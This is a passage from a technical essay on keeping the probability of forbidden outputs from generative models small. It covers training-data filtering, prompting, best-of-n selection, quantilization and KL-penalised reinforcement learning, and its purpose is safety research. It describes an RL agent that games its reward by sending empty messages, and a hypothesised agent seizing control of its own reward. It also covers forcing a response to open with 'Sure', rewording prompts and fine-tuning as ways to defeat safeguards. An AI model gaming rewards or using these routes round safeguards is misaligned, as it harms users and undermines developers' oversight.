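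| Next token | Before | Delete "50" and rescale | Lower "50" | Lower "50" and raise "5" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "500" (forbidden) | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| "50" (forbidden) | 0.30 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| "5" (permitted) | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.65 |
| Others (permitted) | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Total forbidden | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.32 |

Lowering "50" alone makes the model more dangerous, because the total probability of forbidden outputs rises from 0.80 to 0.85 and the correct dose becomes less likely. A developer who tested only the listed example would see its probability fall from 0.30 to 0.04 and conclude that the training had worked. Pairing the forbidden token with a permitted one removes the problem here, because the changes to all the other scores cancel and the probability moves to "5".

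In a real network, the cancellation is incomplete. All the tokens' scores come from the same internal vector, so a change that separates "5" from "50" also raises the score of any token that resembles "5" more than it resembles "50", whether or not that token is permitted. The effect on other prompts is just as hard to predict.

Pushing probability out of a gap in an image model can also move it somewhere undesirable. When Chandran and colleagues sharpened a diffusion model's score, they got blank images in place of repeated shapes. They used no forbidden examples, but a developer who does use them has to check new samples against the whole forbidden region to see where the probability went.

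## Removing content from the training data

Training a model to avoid known forbidden examples can shift their probability to other forbidden outputs. A developer can instead delete forbidden content before training, so that the model never learns it. For example, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automated filters that removed personal data and "not safe for work" content from a language model's training text, and plans to filter for individual harms in the future.

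Whether the model leaves the resulting gap empty depends on how the removed content relates to the data that remain.

### Facts, combinations and conclusions

Suppose a developer removes the six-digit code of a particular safe, every description of a purple giraffe, and the equation 37 × 43 = 1,591. The code is an independent fact that nothing else in the data helps predict, so a model can only guess it, with a one-in-a-million chance of being right. The purple giraffe is a new combination of parts that remain, since the data still describe giraffes and purple things. The equation is a conclusion from the rules of multiplication, which many other equations illustrate.

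Generalization doesn't help a model find the code. But a model that could never describe an animal in an unfamiliar colour, or multiply an unfamiliar pair of numbers, would generalize poorly. Because the data don't show why an example is missing, models that get better at permitted cases they haven't seen tend to get better at the removed ones too.

Kalai and Vempala's theorem on false statements covers only facts like the code. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) add a class of unseen statements that the data make plausible but don't settle, each with a probability between α and β of being true. They trained models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and DNA sequence changes with given effects, then counted exact matches with results from after the models' knowledge cutoffs. The models proposed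 some of these results, and proposed more of them when a larger share of the training facts occurred exactly once.

Their theory also bounds how often this happens. If we ignore calibration and sampling error, the expected probability of true unseen statements from the plausible class is between α(1 − ρ)μ and βμ. Here μ is the share of training facts that occur once, and ρ is the share of the model's probability on unseen statements that goes to those with no support in the data. With α = 0.1, β = 0.5, ρ = 0.5 and μ = 0.2, the range is 1% to 10% of outputs. The theory concerns discoveries that nobody has written down, but a deleted fact can be just as plausible given the remaining data. The bounds apply to the total, so they don't show how much probability any one deleted fact receives.

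### When missing combinations come back

Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Bias and Generalization in Deep Generative Models*, controlled which combinations of features their image models saw. One dataset showed a disc with five possible sizes, nine horizontal positions, nine vertical positions and five proportions of red, for a total of 2,025 combinations. They trained GANs and VAEs on between 10 and 400 of these. With 10 to 20 combinations, the models reproduced the training combinations almost exactly and added hardly any others. With about 100, they produced a significant number of new ones. Images of three handwritten digits gave the same pattern. Halving or doubling the number of training images made no difference, nor did using a network with 24 million parameters instead of 3 million.

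Another of their experiments works much like a filter. Each image contained two objects, and the researchers restricted one pair of shapes to about a quarter of the possible colour pairs. With four shape pairs and four colour pairs, 5 of the 24 generated images of the restricted pair had a colour pair it never had in training. With nine of each, 26 of 37 did, and those 26 made up about 2% of all the generated images. The restricted pair appeared about as often in the generated images as in the training data, so the new colour pairs took probability from the permitted ones. The experiment used GANs and VAEs, which are older systems, but the diffusion models that drew the same shape twice also recombined familiar parts in a forbidden way.

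A model can learn that a combination is missing from the training data if that combination would otherwise have been common. If a simple rule predicts that the removed combination should appear m times, the chance that it never appears is about e^(−m). Suppose the initial odds are 1,000 to 1 for the simple rule over the same rule with an exception for that combination. With m = 3, the absence still leaves odds of about 50 to 1 for the simple rule, but with m = 20, the odds are almost 500,000 to 1 for the exception. Neural networks don't calculate such odds, but training with log loss has a similar effect, because the loss rises with the probability a model gives to the missing combination. If the removed content was rare, as detailed instructions for causing mass harm are likely to be, its absence looks like chance.

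However, models don't combine all the facts they have learned. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained models that answered questions about single facts with 97% accuracy, such as who a person's closest friend was or when that friend was born. The models failed when asked directly for the birth date of the person's closest friend. Training on combined facts helped with new questions about the people who appeared in those combinations, but never with questions about anyone else. The models had to answer in a single pass, without writing out an intermediate step. A user could still ask the two simple questions in turn, so this failure gives a developer little protection.

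### Completing a string that the model would almost never produce

Huszár's note *PCFG vs LLM* describes a language whose strings consist of n a's followed by n b's. The source picks each n with probability 0.2 × 0.8^(n−1). Suppose a developer removes the string with n = 5, which makes up 8.2% of the source's output. A model trained long enough on the rest should give aaaaabbbbb almost no probability. Huszár hypothesizes that the same model, given aaaaabb, will still add the three missing b's with probability close to 1.

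A language model can give a removed string negligible probability and still complete it when prompted, because the string's probability is a product of one factor per token. After filtering, about 36% of strings begin with five a's, and in all of them the next letter is another a. Suppose the model gives b a probability of 10⁻¹² at that point but otherwise follows the rule that the counts must match. The whole string then has a probability of about 3.6 × 10⁻¹³. But if a user types aaaaab, the improbable letter is already in the prompt, and the model completes the string almost every time. Training doesn't correct this, because no string in the filtered data begins with aaaaab, so the model's behaviour after that prompt has no effect on its loss.

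The note proposes this test without running it, but Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) ran a similar one in *Position*. They trained a transformer on the full language and gave it eight-letter prompts in which an a followed a b, an order that never occurs in training. It completed 43.7% of them with equal numbers of a's and b's, which an untrained model never did. They also trained one model with extra misleading examples and another with extra helpful ones. All three reached the same test loss, but their success rates on these prompts differed greatly.

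Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, extended the experiment to six formal languages and five kinds of network. No network was best on all of them. The transformer did best on languages that require nesting or matching counts, but it did worse than random guessing on a simpler language, which only requires an even number of a's after an initial b. A transformer trained on the language of a's and b's first learned a larger set of strings that obeyed the easier rule, and only later narrowed this set to the language itself. If models learn simple rules first, then when a filter turns a simple rule into a rule with exceptions, they will learn the exceptions late. Huszár suggests removing every string with a prime n, and predicts that a model will learn the full language before it learns to leave out the primes, if it ever does.

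### Inferring what a filter removed

Evidence for a removed fact can also remain scattered across the training data. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between known cities and five cities identified only by codes such as "City 50337". The known cities were all at least 2,000 km from the hidden city, and the distances contained random error. No training document named the hidden city. After about 5,000 examples per hidden city, the model could name the city 56% of the time when asked directly, without writing out its reasoning. It could also answer questions about the city's country and typical food.

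In other tasks, models learned simple functions from pairs of inputs and outputs, and estimated a coin's bias from individual flips. It takes at least 122 flips to distinguish, with 90% confidence, a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time. 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models distinguished the two coins correctly, as measured by the probabilities they gave to each answer. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks used to compare them. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models have a related ability to draw inferences about later examples using facts from earlier training data.

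These experiments made inference easier than a real filter would. Each training set consisted of thousands of examples about a few hidden values, while web text might contain only a few clues to a removed fact, scattered among irrelevant material. Treutlein and colleagues found this kind of inference unreliable and thought the models of 2024 unlikely to use it for anything dangerous. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists as an open question whether unsafe capabilities can emerge in practice from data that has passed a filter. I would not assume a removed conclusion is out of reach just because today's model fails to infer it, since a later model trained on the same data might succeed.

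### How well filtering removes knowledge

Filtering works best on detailed knowledge that few documents contain. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. Their strongest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list. This removed 8.42% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in the final phase. Another version sent the documents flagged in the final phase to a classifier, and removed only 4.96% of that phase's documents. The classifier used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

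The filtered models scored about at chance when they had to judge each possible answer separately, and they did no measurably worse on unrelated tests. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on relevant text, more than ten times as many as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid the other models' safeguards. This suggests that the filtered models lacked the knowledge, rather than having it but not using it in their answers.

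In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical tokens. In the largest models, removing documents raised the loss on medical text to that of an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computation, and removing tokens raised it to that of one trained with less than a seven-thousandth. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams. Token filtering slightly lowered their scores in biology, but not in other subjects.

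Larger models trained on filtered data can do better on the removed content even as they fall further behind unfiltered models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) compares models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters, trained with and without a class of proteins that could be misused. One test measured how well the models' rankings of mutation effects correlated with laboratory results. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation for the removed class rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it, which is 36% as much (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%). The gap widened because the unfiltered models improved faster. Since the forbidden mass depends on what the filtered model can do, not on how far it lags behind an unfiltered one, the wider gap is consistent with the claim that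 better models restore more of what a filter removes.

The damage was also uneven across protein families. One family accounted for about 77.5% of the largest model's loss in language modelling, while mutation scores hardly changed for two others. The filter may have had little effect on those two because other proteins contain the same patterns, or because even the unfiltered model had learned little about them. Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored the lost performance, at a cost of about $80 in computing time for the largest model, but it requires having the removed data.

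### Why filtering doesn't limit forbidden mass

A filter misses some forbidden documents. Suppose one document in 10,000 is forbidden and the filter catches 99% of the forbidden ones. A model that matches the remaining data then has a forbidden mass of about one in a million. To reduce that mass to 10⁻¹², the filter could miss no more than one in every 100 million forbidden documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) calls getting good labels at scale a critical challenge for filtering. Rathi and Radford's best token classifier disagreed with their reference labels on 11% of tokens. When they added errors to its labels, filtering quickly became less effective.

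A model may also learn a lot from the few examples that a filter misses. Rathi and Radford mention that GPT-2 picked up some basic French from short quotations in English documents. They warn that sufficiently large models might learn dangerous skills from a few missed examples, in which case the benefit of filtering would start to shrink as models grow. They tested no models with more than 1.8 billion parameters.

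Test scores near chance don't give a limit either. One test that O'Brien and colleagues used has 1,076 questions with four choices each, so the standard error of a score from guessing is about 1.3 percentage points. A model that knew 19 of the answers and guessed the rest would be expected to score only about one standard error above chance. If one of those 19 answers was the fact that mattered, the filter would have failed without visibly affecting the score.

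Filtered models also still generate text about the removed subject. One of Rathi and Radford's models wrote that bone cysts are "a type of bacteria". Such a model may put little probability on the forbidden region if that region contains only correct medical advice. But if the region includes all medical advice, the filter has replaced good answers with bad ones and left the region's total probability high.

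### Recognising which case applies

A developer can start by asking whether an expert who had only the remaining data could produce the removed content. The developer can then remove something harmless of the same kind, train models of several sizes on the rest, and test whether they produce it anyway.

| | Independent fact | New combination | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could an expert produce it from the remaining data? | Only by guessing | Yes, by joining familiar parts | Yes, by working it out |
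| What happens as models improve? | They still guess | They produce it more often, if the data contain many similar combinations | They reach it more often |
| What must a prompt supply? | The fact itself | The names of the parts, or the start of the output | A question, and perhaps a missing premise |

Most real subjects mix all three. A dangerous procedure might depend on a few measurements that only specialists know, on ordinary laboratory methods, and on reasoning that connects them. Removing the measurements may leave a model unable to describe the procedure correctly, but removing only the finished instructions leaves all three parts in the training data.

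Toxic language mostly comes from combining familiar material, because an insult needs no rare facts. This may explain why O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on data without toxic text weren't consistently harder to misuse. They suggest that filtering can prevent a model from acquiring precise knowledge, but not tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to help with harmful requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly finds that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

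O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and their filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. The filter had removed the facts but not the ability to read and use them. Combining filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text, prevented this. But no defence they tested withstood fine-tuning together with a prompt that supplied the missing facts.

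An answer copied from the prompt adds little danger, since the user already had it. A more revealing test supplies one missing fact and asks questions that the prompt doesn't answer. If the model can now answer several questions that it failed before, those answers were conclusions that depended on the missing fact. Failing this test is weaker evidence than passing it. In experiments by Treutlein and colleagues, GPT-3.5 inferred less from up to 200 examples in a prompt than from training on thousands, and the researchers didn't let it reason step by step about the examples in the prompt.

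## Keeping a small probability small under prompting, selection and optimisation

A forbidden mass of 10⁻¹² is the probability that a model produces a forbidden output when it samples whole outputs from its own distribution q. But users write prompts, developers pick the best of several drafts, and further training pushes the model toward outputs that score well. Each of these replaces q with another distribution r. If r gives no output more than c times the probability that q gives it, then summing over the forbidden region B shows that r(B) is at most c·q(B). The original limit is therefore still useful if c is known and not too large.

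### Prompts

Write P for probability under the model's own distribution. The chance of a forbidden output after a prompt x is

P(B|x) = P(B and x)/P(x) ≤ P(B)/P(x).

A prompt that begins one in a thousand of the model's own outputs can raise a forbidden mass of 10⁻¹² to at most 10⁻⁹. Few prompts are that common. A ten-token prompt with a log loss of 3 nats per token has a probability of about 9 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is smaller than the forbidden mass. For any prompt that rare, the bound is above 1 and so places no limit on the probability of forbidden output.

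The deleted string of a's and b's is a worst case. The prompt aaaaab is as improbable as the whole string, so the bound is 1, and the model comes very close to it.

If users' prompts followed the model's own distribution, the average of P(B|x) over all prompts would equal P(B). But users have no reason to write that way, and an attacker can try many rewordings of a request, as Angell and colleagues did, and keep the one that works best. A guarantee about prompted use must therefore bound P(B|x) for every prompt, which requires a different kind of certificate.

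### Restricting a model to feasible outputs

The same arithmetic applies when a developer restricts what a model may output. In an example from Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a system learns a distribution from examples of good burritos, then has to build one with equipment that can make only certain kinds. The obvious method is to sample from the learned distribution restricted to the feasible burritos.

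Suppose the learned distribution gives a total probability of 10⁻¹⁵ to safe feasible burritos and 10⁻¹³ to dangerous feasible ones, with nearly all the rest on safe burritos that the equipment can't make. An unrestricted sample would almost never be dangerous, but 99% of samples restricted to feasible burritos would be. In the two-interval example, if only numbers between 1.3 and 1.7 are feasible, every output is forbidden, however small q(B) was. Only a probability of exactly zero would prevent this, because the sampler would then have nothing to return.

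Forcing the first word of a language model's response can be enough to make a rare harmful output common. Suppose a model refuses a request all but one time in a million, and 90% of the answers it does give are harmful. If a developer forces every response to begin with "Sure", about 90% of the responses will be harmful.

Taylor suggested measuring the danger by minus the logarithm of the feasible set's probability. If that probability is 1/1,000, the measure is 6.9 nats, and the restriction can raise the forbidden mass at most a thousandfold. Stuart Armstrong's *The radioactive burrito and learning from positive examples* (2017) pointed out that the measure depends on what the examples happen to have in common. In his story, a burst of cosmic rays made all the example burritos slightly radioactive. Once the radiation has faded, no ordinary burrito matches the examples, so the measure is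 infinite. Adding burritos full of tiny machines that filter out ordinary carbon to the feasible set lowers the measure, because those burritos have the right radioactivity.

Taylor replied that burritos containing such machines would also be very unnatural. Armstrong answered that the examples allowed for some metal, because some contained bits of foil, but not for normal radioactivity. He granted that a better example might exist. His point applies to any model that has learned an accidental rule too strictly, because outputs that break that rule can be less probable than outputs that break an important one.

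### Choosing among samples

In best-of-n sampling, a developer draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability of ending up with an output y, assuming no ties. It is

F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ,

where F(y) is the chance that a single draw scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the chance that it scores lower. The two differ by q(y), and neither is above 1, so the difference of their nth powers is at most n·q(y). The forbidden mass therefore rises at most n times. If the score ranks every forbidden output above every permitted one, it rises to 1 − (1 − q(B))ⁿ, which is almost exactly n·q(B) when that is small. If the score ranks forbidden outputs last, it falls to q(B)ⁿ.

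With n = 1,000, selection can raise a forbidden mass of 10⁻¹² to at most 10⁻⁹. To guarantee a forbidden mass of at most 10⁻¹² after selection without assuming anything about the score, a developer would need at most 10⁻¹⁵ before selection.

Quantilization, which Taylor introduced, has a similar limit. A quantilizer ranks outputs by score, keeps the top fraction f of the model's probability, and samples from the remaining outputs in their original proportions. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates that no output becomes more than 1/f times as likely. A quantilizer that keeps the top 1% can therefore raise a probability of 10⁻¹² to at most 10⁻¹⁰. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), expected harm is also at most 1/f times what it is under the original model, and quantilization is optimal among strategies with that limit.

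These factors multiply when selection is repeated. Choosing the best of 10 continuations at each of 12 points in a text can raise an output's probability by a factor of up to 10¹², which uses up the whole margin. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

The limit also applies only to an exact quantilizer. A network trained on selected demonstrations can put probability on actions that no demonstrator took, and the factor 1/f doesn't limit that probability. Carey trained networks to imitate the best-scoring human demonstrations in three simple games with flawed scores. These networks did better on the designers' real goal than agents trained only to maximise the flawed score. But they clearly beat plain imitation in only one game, which wasn't the one where the theory guarantees their performance.

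### The price of a forbidden output in nats

Developers commonly fine-tune language models by reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of outputs that earn a high reward. They subtract a penalty, β·KL(r||q), from the reward to keep the tuned model r from drifting too far from the original model q. The tuned model is on the left of this divergence, whereas the model was on the right in the excess loss. Beirami and colleagues give the known solution, in which r(y) is proportional to q(y)·e^(reward(y)/β).

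Suppose forbidden outputs earn a reward of 1 and all others earn 0. The odds of a forbidden output are then multiplied by e^(1/β), so a modest change in the training setting β can greatly change its probability. If that probability starts at 10⁻¹², it rises to about 2 × 10⁻⁸ when β is 0.1, about 0.05% when β is 0.05, and 99.7% when β is 0.03.

Some developers fix a budget for the divergence instead. The cheapest way to raise the forbidden mass from ε to α is to scale all forbidden outputs up by one factor and all others down by another. This costs

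α·log(α/ε) + (1 − α)·log((1 − α)/(1 − ε)).

At α = 1 the cost is log(1/ε), however long or complicated the outputs are.

| Original forbidden mass | Nats to raise it to 1% | Nats to raise it to 50% | Nats to make it certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.08 | 6.2 | 13.8 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.15 | 9.7 | 20.7 |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.22 | 13.1 | 27.6 |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.29 | 16.6 | 34.5 |

Making a forbidden output a thousand times less likely under the original model adds only 6.9 nats to the KL divergence needed to produce it with certainty. For an output with probability 10⁻¹², the total is 27.6 nats. Over a 1,000-token document, that is less than 0.03 nats per token, which looks like very close agreement with the original.

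A small divergence also does not rule out an enormous change in one output's probability, because the divergence averages the log of the probability ratio over all outputs. Beirami and colleagues prove that best-of-n has a divergence of at most log n − (n − 1)/n, correcting earlier work that treated this as the exact value. For n = 1,000 the limit is 5.9 nats. Best-of-1,000 can raise a probability of 10⁻¹² only to 10⁻⁹, but another model with a divergence of 5.9 nats could raise it to about 23%.

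Whether training uses the allowed divergence this way depends on the reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the original model, which roughly means that extreme values are not very rare, a tuned model can get an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small divergence. For example, suppose a set of forbidden outputs with probability 10⁻¹² mistakenly receives a reward of a million. Raising that probability ten-million-fold, to 10⁻⁵, adds 10 to the average reward and only about 0.00015 nats to the divergence, so no practical divergence penalty would prevent it.

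Kwa and colleagues show that a KL penalty can give good results if the errors in the reward are light-tailed and independent of true quality. The two reward models they examined appeared to be light-tailed, although one test was ambiguous. For one of these models, the highest-scoring string their search found had a log probability of about −1,340 under the original chat model. Producing it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only 0.026, so training could gain more reward from the same divergence in other ways. But Kwa and colleagues expect that errors in real reward models are not independent of quality.

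An exact zero would be safe from all of this, because KL(r||q) is infinite if the changed model r produces anything that the original model q cannot. Other penalties lack this property. For example, total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outputs. If a model moves 1% of its probability onto an output that the original never produced, the penalty is only 0.01.

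### Three policies and a missing inequality

The penalty compares the tuned model with the original model, which is itself only an imitation of people. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) ask what follows if we trust the people but not necessarily the imitation. Here, the trusted policy is the people's behaviour, the base policy is the model trained to predict it, and the proposed policy is the tuned model.

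KL divergence, unlike an ordinary distance, does not obey the triangle inequality, so A can be near B and B near C while A is far from C. Suppose the trusted policy never takes some action and the base policy takes it with probability 10⁻¹². The divergence from the trusted policy to the base policy, which training minimises, is about 10⁻¹² nats, so the imitation is almost perfect by that measure. If a proposed policy takes the action 1% of the time, its divergence to the base policy is only 0.22 nats, but its divergence to the trusted policy is infinite.

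The safety of the tuned model therefore depends on how much probability the imitator gives to actions its demonstrators would never take. Cohen and colleagues argue that even an ideal imitator must give some of these actions meaningful probability.

### What an ideal imitator believes after something new

A Bayesian imitator starts with a weighted list of candidate explanations of the demonstrator's behaviour. Each time it observes an action, it multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability that the candidate gave to that action. Its prediction is the weighted average of the candidates' predictions.

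Suppose a demonstrator has answered "yes" every day for years, and it has never snowed. One candidate always answers "yes", while another answers "yes" until the first snow and "no" from then on. If the second takes ten more bits to describe, and each extra bit halves a candidate's starting weight, its weight is about a thousandth of the first one's. Both predict every answer correctly until it snows, so snowless days never change that ratio. When snow falls, the imitator gives "no" a probability of about 0.1%, although the demonstrator would still say "yes".

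Suppose a tuned model earns a reward for answering "no". Its first "no" after the snow incurs a penalty of about 6.9 nats. That answer also rules out the always-yes candidate, so the imitator then predicts "no" every day. The tuned model can therefore keep answering "no" forever, unlike the demonstrator, without any further penalty.

Cohen and colleagues make this precise with Solomonoff induction, an idealised form of Bayesian prediction. Its candidates are all the computable ones, and each has a prior weight of 2 to the power of minus the length of its program in bits. Let E be an event that happens now for the first time. Their Theorem 1 concerns an agent with a score function U, and any target v below the best expected score that the agent could achieve. The theorem establishes that some policy scores above v at a limited divergence from the imitator. The proof gives a limit of Δ·log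 2 nats, where

Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ(h)) + d.

(The paper divides by log 2 instead, which gives a looser limit.) K of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it, ξ(h) is the probability that the imitator gave to the history h so far, and d is a constant that covers the code for searching through policies.

The proof generalises the snow example:

1. Write a program that searches for a policy with an expected score above v. The search needs U, and it needs the product v·ξ(h) to know when to stop.
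2. Take any candidate in the imitator's list and build a twin that copies it until E happens and then follows the high-scoring policy. The twin is at most Δ bits longer.
3. Until E happens, the twin and the original make identical predictions, so the twin keeps at least 2^(−Δ) of the original's weight.
4. Every candidate has such a twin. Together the twins hold at least about 2^(−Δ) of the total weight, so the imitator gives every sequence of actions at least that fraction of the probability that the high-scoring policy gives it. The divergence is therefore at most Δ·log 2.

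The limit doesn't depend on how long the agent runs afterwards. If Δ were 40 bits, the imitator would give the high-scoring policy a probability of about 10⁻¹², and following that policy would use 27.7 nats of the budget. A more realistic program might take 1,000 bits, or 693 nats. That is far more than the budget for a single conversation, but over a million tokens it averages less than 0.001 nats per token. An agent can also save its budget while it waits for something new, because imitating the base policy exactly uses none of it.

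Concluding that a high-scoring policy is harmful requires an assumption beyond the theorem. Cohen and colleagues assume that the score is imperfect and that nearly maximal scores come from behaviour its designers would reject, such as an agent seizing control of its own reward. If the best-scoring behaviour were safe, being able to reach it easily would be an advantage. Their case for the assumption rests on earlier theoretical work and is strongest for agents capable enough to find and use such strategies.

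### Why more data hardly helps

More demonstrations make the imitator more accurate in familiar situations. They affect the theorem mainly because more of the simple events have already happened, so the next new event takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Their proof uses the event "the clock reaches step T", which is always new when it happens and is easy to describe if T is a round number.

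The simplest such event might lie far beyond the agent's lifetime, so the result alone doesn't show that an opportunity will come soon. But one such event, the clock reaching the next power of ten, happens by the time the agent is ten times its present age, and describing a power of ten mostly means describing its exponent. Increasing the data a millionfold, from a million steps to a trillion, doubles the exponent from 6 to 12. This adds about one bit to the description, and so roughly 0.7 nats to this limit. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, whose developers keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

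### A teacher who stops talking

To see whether a real language model behaves similarly, Cohen and colleagues used Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight model trained only to predict text, both as the base policy and to play a student in conversation with a teacher. They trained an agent to write the teacher's lines and rewarded it according to how positive a separate model judged the student's replies to be. Each conversation stopped at 256 tokens. They built the agent so that its total divergence from Mixtral could not exceed a per-conversation budget of 10 nats in four runs and 20 nats in three. They discarded one 10-nat run in which the agent had learned little.

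With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies too, which the reward model scored as neutral, 0.5 out of 1. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. It used most of its 20 nats in the first few turns, because once a transcript contains several empty lines, Mixtral predicts more of them. With 10 nats, the agent used its budget in the same way but could not always keep sending empty messages.

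Restricting the base model to a set of conversations that makes up one in 22,000 of its outputs gives a KL divergence of about 10 nats from the original, since e¹⁰ is about 22,000. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly answer remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the agent is further from real people than from the base model that imitates them.

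The researchers also doubled the length of the conversations without raising the total divergence budget. Silence stayed about as common with a budget of 10 nats and became more common with 20, though it should have become rarer if the divergence per token determined how strange the behaviour looked. They advise developers to track the total divergence instead of the average per token. As judge, GPT-3.5 preferred the untuned model's conversations to the 10-nat agent's 84.7% of the time and to the 20-nat agent's 88.7% of the time.

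The experiment supports part of the theory by showing that an optimiser can use a small budget to switch a predictive model into a simple pattern that then takes little more of that budget to continue. It doesn't test the step of the proof where behaviour is simple because a short program can search for high-scoring behaviour, since the pattern here was silence, which is simple in itself. The switch also didn't require anything unprecedented to happen first.

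### Whether the argument applies to trained networks

No computer can run Solomonoff induction, and Cohen and colleagues call this the main limitation of their negative result. They reply that Solomonoff induction formalises extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so its failure is a warning about networks that come closer to that ideal. They also cite an argument by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that networks generalize well because they approximate a preference for short programs. The conference version of their paper, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025), still describes current systems as too weak to show the predicted failure exactly.

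A trained network might give a sudden switch to bad behaviour far less probability than an ideal imitator would, or far more. Log loss doesn't determine which, because the training data contain no examples of what demonstrators do after an event that has never happened. The transformers that Reizinger and colleagues trained had the same test loss but differed greatly in how often they completed unfamiliar prompts. The number 2^(−Δ) is therefore a poor estimate of this probability for any particular network. The theorem better supports a narrower conclusion, that perfecting the imitation would not remove the problem.

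The failure may not require a Bayesian imitator. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter under *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* compared the experiment to adversarial examples, which are made by searching for a tiny change to an image that maximises a classifier's error. An optimiser with a KL budget similarly searches the policies close to the base model for behaviour that gets more reward than it should. On this view, an imitator that falls short of the Bayesian ideal would be no safer, because its irregular mistakes would give the optimiser more to exploit.

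### Using the lowest plausible probability

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the base policy with a pessimistic imitator, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) developed in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. The imitator ranks the candidates by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any remaining candidate gives it. If the remaining candidates disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator queries the demonstrator for an action.

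After the first snow, one plausible candidate gives "yes" a probability of 1 and the other gives "no" a probability of 1. Each answer's minimum probability across the two candidates is zero, so the imitator asks the demonstrator. The demonstrator says "yes", and the imitator drops the candidate that predicted "no".

If the true demonstrator is on the list of candidates with starting weight w, it stays among the plausible ones forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. While it does, the lowest probability that any plausible candidate gives an action can't exceed the demonstrator's own. A policy's divergence from the pessimistic imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the demonstrator, so a budget measured against the imitator is at least as strict as one measured against the demonstrator. If the demonstrator would never take an action, a policy that stays within a finite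 budget can't take it either.

The protection is much weaker for actions that the demonstrator takes very rarely. If people do something with probability 10⁻¹², 27.6 nats are enough to make it certain. Small probabilities can also grow without an optimiser. An imitator that asks for help with probability θ takes each action, alone or through the demonstrator, at most 1 + θ times as often as the demonstrator would. But these factors multiply over many steps. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove a general limit on how far an unlikely event's probability can rise, but the limit improves only with the cube of the logarithm of the original probability.

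In a toy test of the imitator, an employee of a travel agency chose four yes-or-no features of a restaurant for each of three clients. The imitator had to learn the probabilities of these choices, and clients would leave if the choices stopped matching their tastes. There were 531,441 candidates, and α was 10⁻¹⁴. For one combination of features, the plausible candidates gave probabilities from 0.11 to 0.44, so the imitator used 0.11. Over 32,768 steps it asked for help about 487 times on average, or for roughly 4% of the recommendations, and no client left in 20 runs.

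### What the pessimism costs

The theoretical limit on requests for help is far less encouraging than the toy problem. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the cubes of the asking probabilities have an expected sum of at most

|A|·α⁻³·(24/w + 12),

where |A| is the number of possible actions. With two actions, w = 10⁻⁶ and a 1% chance of losing the true demonstrator, α is 10⁻⁸ and the limit is about 5 × 10³¹. Reducing that chance to 10⁻¹² raises the limit to about 5 × 10⁶¹. For the toy problem the formula gives about 2 × 10⁵⁰, against a few hundred actual requests, so it may be far too pessimistic. But a developer can't rely on the toy result for a different problem.

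The imitator can also keep making requests forever even if the sum of cubes is finite. If its chance of asking at step t were 1/√t, the cubes of those chances would sum to about 2.6, but it would ask about two million times in its first trillion steps.

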